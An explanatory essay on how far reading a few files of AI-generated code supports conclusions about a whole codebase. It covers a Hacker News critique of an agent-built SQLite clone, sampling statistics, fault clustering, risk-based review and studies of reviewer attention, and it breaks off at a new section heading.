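# Judging AI-generated code by reading a few files: what spot-checks can show, and what gives stronger evidence

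## What a spot-check of code is and what people use it for

A spot-check of code means reading a few of a program's files and drawing a conclusion about the whole codebase. A codebase is all the text files that make up a program, and it can have anywhere from a handful to many thousands. People spot-check code when they want a quick opinion before they adopt a piece of software or join a project. They now also do it with AI-generated code, which is code that a language model wrote, whether or not a person edited it afterwards.

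One such check took place in February 2026 on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. A developer had used several coding agents to build an imitation of SQLite, a small database engine that applications use to store records on disk and find them again. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to write files, run programs, read the error messages and try again, with little supervision. The developer used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with two agents per model, and they produced about 19,000 lines of code in the programming language Rust.

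A commenter "looked over some of the code" and came back unimpressed. It was nowhere near SQLite in quality, speed or size, and the commenter gave particulars:

- The engine had no concurrency, so it could not work on several requests at once.
- It stored records in fixed-size blocks called pages, with extra pages for records too big for one. A note in the code marked the job of releasing old extra pages as still to do. Until someone does that job, a database file can grow even when the data in it does not.
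- Before adding a page to its list of free pages, the engine went through the entire list to make sure the page was not there already. Starting from an empty list, releasing *n* pages this way takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 50 million for 10,000 pages.
- The planner, which decides how to find the rows that a query asks for, covered only simple searches of a single table.
- The code copied large blocks of memory needlessly, which the commenter called "kind of a newbie Rust mistake".

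But the commenter also wrote, "It does seem like a codebase that would basically work," because it had the necessary components and its architecture was not insane. The commenter expected bugs but thought the AI could probably remove them with more testing, and that the result might then suit an application without complex needs. One possible advantage over SQLite, in the commenter's view, was that the new engine wouldn't corrupt memory, though it might lose data, because it avoided the Rust features that allow memory errors.

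### Three steps and two questions

The comment contains three steps that usually run together in a reader's mind.

1. Choose the files. The commenter did not explain the choice. The faults on the list come mostly from the storage code and the planner, where a person who knows databases would probably look first. Nothing on it concerns how the engine interprets the text of a query or recovers after a crash.
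2. Read them. Anyone who scrolls past a "to do" note can see it. Spotting the needless copying takes some knowledge of Rust, and the slow search looks harmless until the reader wonders what happens when the list gets long.
3. Generalise to the rest. "Would basically work" is a claim about all 19,000 lines, including the ones the commenter never opened.

Keeping the steps separate matters because doing one well does not correct errors in another. An expert can read three files without making a mistake and still be wrong about the codebase if those files differ from the rest.

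Some claims about a whole codebase can be checked without generalising from a sample. Rust's compiler stops a program from accessing memory it shouldn't, and a programmer can suspend some of those checks only inside blocks marked "unsafe". A text search through every file will find all such blocks in the project's own code, though not in the libraries it relies on. The commenter may therefore have searched every file before saying that the engine had no unsafe code, but no such search could show that it would basically work. The commenter presents both claims the same way, without indicating that the evidence for them may differ.

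People use spot-checks to judge whether code is good and whether an AI wrote it. On Hacker News, nobody had to ask the second question because the developer had announced the use of agents at the start. Elsewhere it can be the only question, for instance for a teacher grading programming homework or the maintainer of a project that refuses AI contributions.

The same observation can be strong evidence about the quality of code but weak evidence about its origin. Needless copying slows a program down no matter who wrote it, so it is relevant to quality. It is only weak evidence that a machine wrote the code, since the commenter says human beginners do it too. Inferring that a machine wrote the code because it looks careless, or that the code must be careless because a machine wrote it, requires a separate argument in each case.

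### What "good" covers

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that software has a stated property. The property has to be stated because programmers mean several things by a "good" program, and nobody can collect evidence that a program is good until they have decided what they mean.

A program is correct if it does what it should on all the inputs it has to handle. It is secure if an attacker cannot make it leak or destroy data or carry out an unauthorized user's commands. It is fast enough if it keeps up with the load its users will put on it. It is maintainable if another programmer or agent can understand it and change it without breaking it. A defect is a fault in the code that can make the program do something wrong, insecure or unacceptably slow. Muddled code that runs perfectly has no defect in this sense, but whoever changes it next is more likely to introduce one.

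The verdict on the database engine mixes all of these. The slow search affects only speed, and only for someone who releases a great many pages. It would make no noticeable difference in an application with a few hundred records. In the sentence about eating data and not corrupting memory, the commenter credits the engine with one security property but not with correctness, which is most of what matters in a database. The remark about the architecture is mostly about maintenance. The commenter can consistently say that the engine is "not good" compared with SQLite and that it "would basically work" for an undemanding application.

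Another participant in the discussion had a narrower standard. This person uses SQLite only because it is reliable. When data turns out to be damaged, they can assume the fault lies elsewhere and save the time of checking SQLite. They complained that the imitation didn't give them that assurance.

### Where a spot-check sits among other checks

A spot-check is easy to confuse with the routines professional programmers already use to examine code. A team usually keeps its codebase in a repository, which stores the files and the history of every change. A programmer records a finished piece of work there as a commit, then sends one or more commits to colleagues as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the codebase. In code review, someone other than the author reads the proposal, comments on it, and either approves it or sends it back for revision. The team merges the changes into the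 shared codebase only after approval.

Besides reading some of the code, reviewers normally have a test suite, a collection of automatic checks that run the program and compare its behaviour with what its developers expect. One critic of the database project cared only about the test results, arguing that anyone whose program does not pass SQLite's public test suite has not built SQLite.

In a code review, unlike a spot-check, the reviewer is supposed to read the whole change, and usually has to judge only that change, not the thousands of files around it. A reviewer who opens three of thirty changed files and approves all thirty has in practice done a spot-check. Researchers have measured how often reviewers do this.

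Another story from the same discussion illustrates how much the impression from a quick look can differ from the result of a review. A programmer gave an AI tool a repository of high-precision arithmetic code with plenty of tests and asked for an addition to the code. The tool produced code that included tests and followed the existing style. By the time the programmer had reviewed it and corrected the faults, hardly any of the tool's code was left. This is one person's recollection of one task, so it doesn't show how common the experience is.

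### Why people read only a part

Agents have made writing code much faster, but people still read it no faster than before. In *The Pulse*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, Gergely dates the change in mood among engineering managers to January 2026, when directors began to talk about the bottleneck in building software moving from coding to review.

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed the survey. Kerner (2026) reported the results in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* for the technology news site VentureBeat. Half of the respondents said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25 percent since they adopted AI tools, and 67 percent said that pull requests had grown in size. Review capacity was named as the biggest bottleneck in delivering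 software by 45 percent. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

In the survey, 82 percent of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Yet 58 percent said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11 percent mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Manual review therefore often stops short of reading and understanding every line. And 68 percent said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need a closer look. Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that nobody can read so much line by line and still do the rest of the job, "so people skim". CodeRabbit sells AI code review and sponsored the survey, so it benefits if people believe that human reviewers cannot cope. The figures are also opinions and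 self-reports, which are better evidence of how pressed people feel than of what they do.

Developers can check their code before a colleague sees it. In Sonar's *2026 State of Code Developer Survey report*, based on 1,149 responses from October 2025, only 48 percent of developers said they always verified AI-generated code before committing it, although 96 percent did not fully trust it. For 38 percent, reviewing such code took more effort than reviewing code written by human colleagues. Sonar, like CodeRabbit, sells tools for checking code. Its 48 percent does not contradict LeadDev's 82 percent, because Sonar asked what an author always does before a commit, while LeadDev asked what a team does with most changes before a merge.

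The developers in that survey attributed 42 percent of their committed code to AI and expected the share to reach 65 percent by 2027. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, the next in the series, the share had already reached 65 percent, and 76 percent of developers could not verify AI-generated code fast enough.

Surveys don't show whether people respond to the load by reading less, but activity logs give better evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) used logs from Jellyfish, whose software lets firms track the work of their engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare the change at a firm that had just adopted them with the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted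 them or never did. The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways, which the data can't prove.

After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. Finished work did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates ruled out a gain of more than 12 percent. The extra work was held up in review, where reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports that, in other data, large gains in writing code also shrank on the way to released software because the human stages did not speed up to match.

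In November, Chen and Stratton updated their paper with data up to August 2026, covering 655 firms and 720,542 engineers. Woodruff (2026), a software developer, went through the new figures in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. After the adoption of agents, pull requests rose 35.7 percent, and the time from opening one to its approval rose 56.1 percent. Part of that increase was waiting for a reviewer, but active review also took 58.5 percent longer. Finished work rose 13.7 percent, a borderline result and slightly more than the August version had allowed for. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

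Woodruff had written only days earlier that most overloaded teams turn review into a rubber stamp, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. At these firms, the typical response was slower review with more discussion. Woodruff still had two reservations, that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most and that bug reports don't measure failures in service. The logs are also limited because they record when a reviewer comments or approves, but not which files the reviewer opened or how closely they read them. Longer reviews are therefore evidence against rubber-stamping, but a reviewer can spend hours discussing two files out of twenty.

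Another of the November figures helps explain why spot-checks are common outside such firms. According to Woodruff, people already familiar with the code carried out 82.8 percent of the reviews. The Hacker News commenter was curious about a stranger's codebase, but didn't know the code and had no assigned change to review. The commenter also couldn't ask a programmer who had written the engine line by line, because agents had written it. Few people will read 19,000 lines to answer a passing question, so those who want to judge such a project by reading its code will usually read only part of it.

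The following sections first discuss code quality, covering how much can be learned about the other files from reading a few, what readers notice and miss, and what tests, audits, automated analysis and formal proof can add. They then discuss whether people or AI-code detectors (programs that estimate from the text of code whether a language model wrote it) can recognise AI-generated code, and what can be established instead from provenance records, which are kept with the code to show who or what produced it.

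## What a few files can tell you about the rest: the arithmetic of sampling

How much a reader can learn about a thousand files from five depends on how the reader chose them, how many defects the reader misses, and luck. The effect of luck is the easiest to calculate, so it helps to start by assuming that the reader chooses at random, with every file equally likely to be picked, and never misses a defect. Real readers fall short of both assumptions, and the calculation can allow for that later.

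### Five files out of a thousand

Take a codebase of 1,000 files, 10 of which contain a serious defect, and a reader who opens 5. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The reader could open any of C(1000, 5) different sets of files. Of these, C(990, 5) contain no defective file, because all five have to come from the 990 sound ones. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of missing every defect. For *N* files, *D* of them defective and *n* read, the chance of meeting at least one defective file is therefore

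1 − C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

Statisticians call this a hypergeometric probability. You can calculate it one file at a time. The first file is sound with probability 990/1000, the second with probability 989/999, and so on. The five fractions multiply to 0.951, so the reader has a 4.9 percent chance of encountering a defect.

Reading more files raises the chance slowly, to 18 percent with twenty files and 65 percent with a hundred. Reaching 95 percent takes 258 files, more than a quarter of the codebase. If the codebase has only one fatal file, the formula simplifies to *n*/*N*. Reading five files then gives a 0.5 percent chance, and reaching 95 percent takes 950 files.

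The size of the codebase matters less than people tend to expect. If 1 percent of 100,000 files are defective, a sample of five files has a 4.9 percent chance of including a defective one, and a sample of about 300 has a 95 percent chance. Those 300 files are only 0.3 percent of the codebase, but reading them is about as likely to turn up a defective file as reading 26 percent of the smaller codebase. This holds as long as the share of defective files stays the same, so it doesn't apply to a single fatal file, which gets harder to find as the codebase grows.

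### What five clean files rule out

In practice, the reader knows only that five files looked fine and wants to use that to estimate prevalence, the share of all files that contain a given kind of defect.

If the prevalence is *p* and the codebase is large, *n* random files are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual method is to find the prevalence at which this probability drops to 5 percent and to treat anything higher as ruled out. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

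*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If five randomly chosen files are all clean, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the share of defective files is 45 percent. A codebase in which 40 percent of files are defective would still produce five clean ones about 8 percent of the time, so the reader can't rule it out. Sixty clean files lower the bound to about 5 percent.

"95 percent confidence" means that a reader who always reasons this way will set the bound too low at most one time in twenty. It is not quite the probability that this codebase is below the bound, which also depends on what the reader had reason to believe beforehand. A reader who initially thought every prevalence from 0 to 100 percent equally likely would, after five clean files, be 95 percent sure that it was below 39 percent. That is slightly better than 45 percent, but still too high to justify adopting a database.

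The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/*n*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For sixty files it gives 5 percent, and the exact figure is 4.9. For five files *p* is not small, and the rule gives 60 percent when the exact figure is 45. For two files it gives 150 percent, which is impossible. The rule overstates the bound, which is the safer error, but the exact formula is better below about thirty files. The same arithmetic applies to test runs that all pass, provided the inputs are drawn at random from those users will supply.

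### Readers who miss things

The detection rate is the chance that a reader notices a defect in code they read. Researchers have measured it for various readers and defects, and this section uses one half as a round number.

A reader with that rate has to open a defective file and also recognise the defect, which halves the chance of success with each file. In the 1,000-file codebase, the chance of finding a defect falls from 4.9 percent to about 2.5 percent. Dividing the bound on prevalence by the detection rate raises it from 45 percent to 90 percent. These figures assume that the reader's misses are independent of each other. If the reader can't recognise a certain kind of defect, the detection rate for that kind is zero, and reading more files won't help.

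| Random files read, none seen to be defective | Upper bound on prevalence, perfect reader | Rule of three | Upper bound, reader who notices half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 90% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 52% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 28% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 9.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 2.0% |

After finding no defects in four files, the second reader could not rule out any defect rate with 95 percent confidence. Even if every file in the codebase were defective, this reader would miss all four defects one time in sixteen, or about 6 percent of the time. If the codebase contained one fatal defect, the reader would have only an even chance of noticing it after reading all 1,000 files.

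### What five files can show

A small random sample will usually reveal a common trait. If half the files in a codebase have some trait, such as error messages that give no clue to the cause, five random files will include at least one example 97 percent of the time. If all five have the trait, we can be 95 percent confident that at least 55 percent of the codebase's files do. A reader can therefore learn a good deal about a project's naming, comments or general tidiness in ten minutes.

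One bad file is also enough to show that the codebase has a fault, provided the reader has understood the file correctly. The commenter who looked over the AI-written imitation of SQLite found that the engine searched its whole list of free pages before adding to it. That fault is there whatever the unread files contain, but it is weak evidence of how many other files have faults. One defective file in a random sample of five is compatible with anywhere from 0.5 to 72 percent of all the files being defective.

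Finding no defects is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that none of the 1,000 files are defective and that ten are. Five sampled files are certain to be clean in the first case and 95.1 percent likely to be clean in the second. Finding all five clean therefore raises the probability that the whole codebase is clean from 50 percent to only 51.3 percent, whereas one defective file would have reduced it to zero. People who report that they "looked at a few files and it seemed fine" have usually learned about this little, unless the problem they feared was a common one.

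### Measured prevalence

The figure of ten defective files in a thousand is invented, but *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) provides a measured one. In February 2024, Schreiber and Tippe searched the code-hosting site GitHub for files with comments crediting ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot, Amazon CodeWhisperer or Tabnine. They collected 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and kept 7,117 after dropping those in which the search words appeared outside a comment. CodeQL, a program that looks for known patterns of weakness in source code, flagged 861 of the remaining files, or 12.1 percent, for at least one entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of security weaknesses.

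The figure describes tools that are now well out of date, and only files whose authors chose to credit them. Attackers could not exploit every catalogued weakness, and CodeQL misses others. In the more recent *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 commits that showed traces of any of five AI assistants, across 6,299 public repositories. They ran checking programs on the code before and after each commit and counted the new issues. About 9.1 percent of commits introduced at least one issue, mostly code that was untidy or hard to maintain. Security issues appeared in 1.7 percent of commits and correctness issues, such as the use of a variable that doesn't exist, in 0.5 percent.

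Putting these shares into the formula shows what a random five would turn up, with a reader as thorough as the checking programs.

| What the reader is looking for | Share of files or commits | Chance of at least one in five | Number needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogued weakness, AI-credited files of 2024 | 12.1% | 48% | 24 |
| The same, ChatGPT's Python files only | 16.2% | 59% | 17 |
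| The same, ChatGPT's TypeScript files only | 2.5% | 12% | 119 |
| Any new issue, AI-marked commits | 9.1% | 38% | 32 |
| New security issue, AI-marked commits | 1.7% | 8% | 175 |
| New correctness issue, AI-marked commits | 0.5% | 3% | 548 |

A spot-check of five files therefore has roughly an even chance of catching the most common kinds of problem, but is very unlikely to catch the kinds that make a program fail. These odds are also based on averages over thousands of projects. The share of weak files may range from none in one codebase to a third in another, and the reader doesn't know in advance which kind of codebase they are checking.

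### Faults keep company

CodeQL found 4,241 weaknesses in those 7,117 files, about 0.6 per file, but 88 percent of the files had none and the rest had nearly five each. If the weaknesses had been scattered independently, about 45 percent of files would have contained at least one, and a reader of five random files would almost certainly have opened at least one of them. The correctness issues that Liu and colleagues counted were even more clustered, with 28,931 of them in 1,650 commits. The chance that a random sample includes an affected file depends on the share of files affected, so when defects cluster, the average number per file or per thousand lines makes spot-checks look more powerful than they are.

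Software engineers knew long before language models that faults cluster in a few modules (self-contained units of a program). In 2000, Fenton and Ohlsson published a study of a telephone switching system in which the worst fifth of the modules held 60 percent of the faults found before release. One replication put the share at 63 to 70 percent. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) repeated the study on five releases of an Ericsson product and put the share at 63 to 80 percent. These modules made up between 23 and 39 percent of the code, so they were not simply the biggest.

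Other systems show the same pattern to different degrees. In a Fortran numerical library in heavy use for three decades, every known defect lay in 20 percent of the components, according to *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019). *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) reports that more than 80 percent of modules in two collections of Java and Python projects had no faults, and many of the faulty ones had only one.

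Clustering would help spot-checkers if they could tell where the clusters were. Suppose that in the 1,000-file example a reader could pick out 200 files that held 8 of the 10 defective ones. Five files drawn at random from those 200 would have a 19 percent chance of including a defective file, almost four times the earlier figure. Drawing 62 files from the 200 would give about the same chance of finding a defect as drawing 258 from the full 1,000.

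The obvious clues to which files have the most defects are weak. Most people would try length first, but the evidence on it conflicts. *The Distribution of Program Sizes and Its Implications* (2009) found that in one version of Eclipse, a programming tool, the largest fifth of the files accounted for about 61 percent of the defects reported after release. But the largest files also contain a lot of the code, so they take longer to read. In the Ericsson releases, Galinac Grbac and colleagues found correlations of only 0.06 to 0.37 between a module's size and its number of faults, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one. They concluded that the uneven spread of faults justifies concentrating effort on some modules, but that nobody could yet predict the faults precisely enough to choose which ones.

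Walkinshaw and Minku (2018) tested the idea on 100 GitHub projects in *Are 20% of Files Responsible for 80% of Defects?* The most frequently fixed fifth of the files was involved in about 80 percent of bug fixes. Fewer than half of the longest fifth of files were also in that group. For the files programmers had changed most often, the overlap was 50 to 75 percent in a typical project. Suppose you used a clue about as good as length to choose 200 files, and they included 4 of the 10 defective ones. A spot-check of five of those 200 would find a defect 10 percent of the time, which is twice the rate for files chosen at random but far below the 19 percent you would get if the 200 included 8 defective files.

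Walkinshaw and Minku also doubted that the frequently fixed files were the defective ones. Most fixes touched several files. When programmers changed a file in the most frequently fixed fifth, typically fewer than half of the other files they changed with it were also in that fifth. The researchers suspected that many "buggy" files are just connected to many others, so that a repair elsewhere forces a change in them too.

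Past faults can also mislead about where later ones will appear. In the two releases Fenton and Ohlsson studied, 93 and 77 percent of the faults found before release were in modules that showed none afterwards, perhaps because testers had already fixed them. In the Ericsson replication the figure was between 2 and 26 percent, so faults before release were a fair guide to faults after it. The results probably differ because of how much testing each module received, which neither study could measure.

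The better methods for predicting which files contain faults need data from earlier releases, which a program that agents have just written doesn't have. An abstract in the University of Maryland's *Discussions about Software at UMCP* (2004) describes how Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell used such data from an inventory system to rank its files by expected faults and select the top 20 percent, for fifteen releases in a row.

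### When the reader does not choose at random

People who open a few files out of curiosity almost never choose them at random. They open the file that starts the program, the one at the top of the list, or the one whose job they understand. The formulas above don't apply to such a convenience sample, and adjusting *n* won't correct the error, because it comes from which files the reader never opens. If all ten defective files are among 900 that the reader never thinks to open, even a perfect reading of the other 100 will find none of them.

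Reading files from only one part of the codebase is also less likely to turn up a defect when the defects are clustered. Suppose the 1,000 files are in 20 folders of 50, and all ten defective files are in one folder. A reader who picks a folder at random and reads five random files from it has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the folder with the defects, and then a 69 percent chance of reading at least one defective file, for an overall chance of 3.4 percent. Drawing the five files at random from the whole codebase would raise that to 4.9 percent, however the defective files are distributed.

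Code that agents write may well be clustered in this way, because agents imitate the code they find. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in two versions of a repository that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percent lower on average when the existing code was insecure. In 96 tasks that involved building a new web application next to unrelated finished ones, the share of correct and secure results was only 3.4 percent lower when the finished applications were insecure than when there were none. Telling the agents to be careful reduced the copying but did not stop it.

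A reader who finds one insecure file therefore has reason to look next at files that do a similar job, because they are more likely to contain a second fault than a file picked at random. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) reports nearly identical insecure passages even in unrelated projects, which it attributes to the models they share. The same study found AI-written code concentrated in tests, documentation and the "glue" that joins components, while people still wrote most of the core logic and the security-critical settings. A reader who samples only the AI-written files in such a codebase will learn little about the core logic or security settings.

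Authors may also know which files a reader will open. A contributor who wants a change accepted has good reason to polish the introduction, the main file and the first few tests, and an agent can do that in a minute. If those files are clean, the reader can't infer that the rest are too. Choosing files at random after the code is finished removes this problem, because the author can't know in advance which ones will be read.

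### Better ways to choose

A one-line command can list every file in a repository and pick five at random. The reader should first decide which files belong on the list, since installed libraries and generated tables can outnumber the code that matters. If a 3,000-line file has the same chance of being picked as a 10-line file, most of the code will be underrepresented. Picking random lines and reading the files that contain them corrects for this.

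Financial auditors have long distinguished statistical from judgmental samples. They call a sample statistical only if they chose the items at random and use probability theory to evaluate the result. In a judgmental sample, an experienced auditor picks the items, perhaps the largest payments or the oddest ones. Judgment can be the better way to find an error, as the example of the 200 suspicious files showed. But auditors must not project the result onto the items they didn't check, because they chose the sample for being unusual. Similarly, a programmer who checks only the password-handling code and finds it sound has learned something useful about that code, but can't infer from it that the rest of the code is sound.

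Stratified sampling lets the reader focus on critical files and still estimate how common flaws are in the rest. The reader divides the files into groups and decides separately how much of each to read. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 files handle logins, payments or the deletion of data. With time for 60 files, the reader could read all 20 of these and 40 chosen at random from the other 980. If all 60 are clean, a perfect reader knows that the 20 critical files are sound and can put the prevalence of flawed files among the rest below 7.2 percent. Choosing all 60 at random from the whole codebase would have given a tighter overall bound of 4.9 percent, but with a 29 percent chance of including no critical files.

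People who need to decide whether to accept a codebase can use acceptance sampling, the method factory inspectors use to decide whether to take delivery of a batch. They fix in advance how many items to inspect and how many defective ones to tolerate. A perfect reader who inspects 59 random files and accepts only if all are clean will reject any codebase with 5 percent or more of its files defective at least 95 percent of the time. But this plan also rejects decent code often, and the codebase with 10 defective files in 1,000 would pass only 54 percent of the time. Inspecting 93 files and tolerating one defective file gives the same protection and lets that codebase pass 76 percent of the time, a combination that no plan based on five files comes close to matching.

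The reader often doesn't have to finish the sample. Under the first plan, one defective file is enough to settle the result, and at the 12.1 percent prevalence that Schreiber and Tippe measured, it would turn up after about eight files on average. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a more general stopping rule, in which the reader weighs the evidence after each file. Suppose the reader wants to distinguish a prevalence of 1 percent from one of 5 percent. Each clean file shifts the odds towards 1 percent by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Each defective file shifts them towards 5 percent by a factor of 5, which cancels about 39 clean files. The reader stops when the accumulated odds reach 19 to 1 in either direction. Two defective files among the first eight are enough to reject the code, and a reader who finds none can accept it after 72 files.

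Such rules work only if the reader sets them beforehand and sticks to them. Someone who finds a bad file, dismisses it as an exception and starts counting again will eventually get five clean files in a row from almost any codebase.

Traits that a text search can recognise, like Rust's "unsafe" blocks, need no sampling, so there is no sampling error, but the search pattern may not match the trait. Schreiber and Tippe had to discard 586 files because their search words appeared outside comments. In 280 of these, the word was "from", which programmers also use to load other code. A small random sample is the right way to measure that kind of error. Liu and colleagues drew 100 of the issues their programs had flagged and were able to check 99 by hand; about 86 percent were real. Sampling flagged issues doesn't reveal what the programs missed, so a careful reader would also check some files in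 which the programs found nothing.

### Matching scrutiny to damage

Addy Osmani, a software engineer who writes about AI-assisted programming, proposes in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that people stop trying to read everything equally. Osmani would "tier by risk, not by author", based on a change's "blast radius" (what happens if it breaks), how long the code will stay in use and how many people need to understand it. A change to a settings file should get an automatic check and a glance, while code that handles payments should get tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and review by a person who knows that part of the system. People should spend their time sampling and auditing the process as a whole.

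In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) withdraws his own advice from two years earlier that programmers review every generated line. He argues that the pace of change depends on how much effort it takes to check work nobody has read and to undo a failure the checks miss. Osmani discloses that he helps to build a tool that writes code, but his argument can be judged without relying on his neutrality.

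Sampling only from the critical files makes a spot-check much more likely to include a fatal defect that lies in one of them. Suppose a codebase of 1,000 files has a single fatal defect, and it is in one of the 20 critical files. Five files chosen at random from all 1,000 will include the defective file 0.5 percent of the time, while five chosen at random from the critical 20 will include it 25 percent of the time. Reading all 20 guarantees opening that file. A reader who notices half of all defects then has a 50 percent chance of catching this one, the same chance as if they had read the whole codebase.

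The expected saving from reading a file is the chance that it has a defect, times the chance that the reader notices the defect, times the damage it would do. Potential damage alone is therefore too simple a guide to which files to read. Suppose a reader notices half of all defects. If a file has a 1 percent chance of a defect that would cost $100,000, reading it is worth $500. If the defect would cost only $1,000, reading the file is worth $5, which is less than the reader's time costs. But if that second file has a 12 percent chance of a defect, reading it is worth $60 and may well justify a few minutes. When a defect is very hard to notice, even a critical file can be better suited to some other check.

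The chance of a defect is probably the hardest of the three quantities to judge from the code itself. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), which draws on design work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 software professionals, also recommends effort in proportion to risk. But it points out that a language model presents every line with the same apparent confidence, whether the task was routine or difficult. Reviewers who know a colleague can guess which parts that person rushed, but they have no such guide to a model's code.

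Some evidence suggests that code where a flaw would be more dangerous is also more likely to have one, which would make Osmani's rule work better than it needs to. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write Python for 26 security-sensitive tasks, ten times under each of two set-ups. Two checking programs found nothing wrong with 54 percent of the first drafts from the best model, Opus 4.8, and 31 percent from the weakest, Haiku 4.5. Even the best model therefore had findings in 46 percent of its drafts, compared with 12.1 percent of the ordinary files from 2024. The gap may be smaller in everyday work, because the tasks came from a benchmark designed around well-known weaknesses and newer models have since appeared.

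The proposal also relies on somebody sorting the files correctly. Osmani has coding agents make a first pass over incoming pull requests to separate the risky from the safe, then spends a few minutes confirming the safe ones and reads the risky ones carefully. A dangerous change misclassified as safe would therefore get only a quick check. Walkinshaw and Minku observed fixes that spanned many files, which suggests that this can happen even when the sorting is careful, because a fault in one file often involves others that seem unrelated.

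A reviewer can check the sorting by drawing random files from the safe pile and reading them as though they were critical. If the reviewer reads 59 of the 980 files, makes no mistakes, and finds that all 59 belong there, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the files in the pile are misplaced. This check would expose a sorting method that fails often, but it has only a 6 percent chance of finding a single misplaced payments file.

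## What reviewers look at and how much they find

The calculations so far assumed that a reader notices half the defects in the code they read. Researchers have measured the real share by hiding defects in code and asking programmers to review it. The share found depends on the kind of defect, and sometimes on the file's position in the list, because reviewers don't give every file the same attention.

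### Where attention goes

GitHub and most other review tools list changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects to see whether the order matters. Human reviewers had commented on 26,685 of them, and files near the top received more comments than files near the bottom. The correlation was modest, at −0.20, but it held after the researchers allowed for the size of each change, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since a reviewer can read a file carefully and find nothing wrong with it.

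To measure attention more directly, the same team ran an experiment with 106 participants, most of them software developers. Each reviewed a change to five short Java files without being told that the first and last contained a defect. In one, a comment stated that customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get a 10 percent discount, but the code gave it only to levels 3 and 4. In the other, a missing "break" statement made the program apply the British shipping rate and then double the result. About half the participants saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the rest reviewed the change with those two files swapped.

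When the discount file came first, 34 of 56 reviewers (61 percent) found its defect, compared with 18 of 50 (36 percent) when it came last. The researchers report this drop as "64% lower odds", where the odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who didn't. For the shipping defect, the rates were 52 percent when its file came first and 43 percent when it came last, a difference that could be due to chance. The first file was on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet about three quarters of the participants said afterwards that position had made no difference.

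The effect is harder to see in the later history of real projects. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) followed files from 330,343 pull requests to see whether the next pull request to change the same file was a bug fix. This was true of 56.7 percent of files in first position and 61.5 percent of those in thirtieth, and position explained almost none of the variation. The study counted a pull request as a bug fix if a commit message contained a word such as "fix", "error" or "fail", a test so broad that more than half of all the files qualified.

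The size of the change had a clearer effect on attention. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds of a comment on any given file by about 8.7 percent, which compounds to a 60 percent drop over ten more files. Files that received comments were no less likely to need a fix later. This could mean the comments prevented few bugs, or that reviewers commented most on the files that were hardest to get right.

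Fatigue is probably one reason reviewers neglect later files. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by the same researchers, 57.6 percent said that alphabetical order made them switch context more often and added to their fatigue, because it separates related files.

Careful reading is also slow. In an eye-tracking experiment, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (*Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 2026) gave 32 software practitioners up to ten minutes for each file of about 77 lines. At ten minutes per 77 lines, reading the 19,000-line imitation of SQLite would take about 41 hours.

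In a study by Bouraffa and colleagues, cited by Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 44.6 percent of reviewers departed from alphabetical order, often to start with the largest changes, the tests or the files mentioned in the description. Within a file, eye-tracking studies have found that programmers look most at function calls, where one piece of code runs another. Someone browsing a stranger's repository is even freer to choose what to read, but the file list is usually alphabetical there too, so a spot-check that starts at the top and stops when the reader gets tired probably has a similar bias toward the first files.

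### How people review AI-written pull requests

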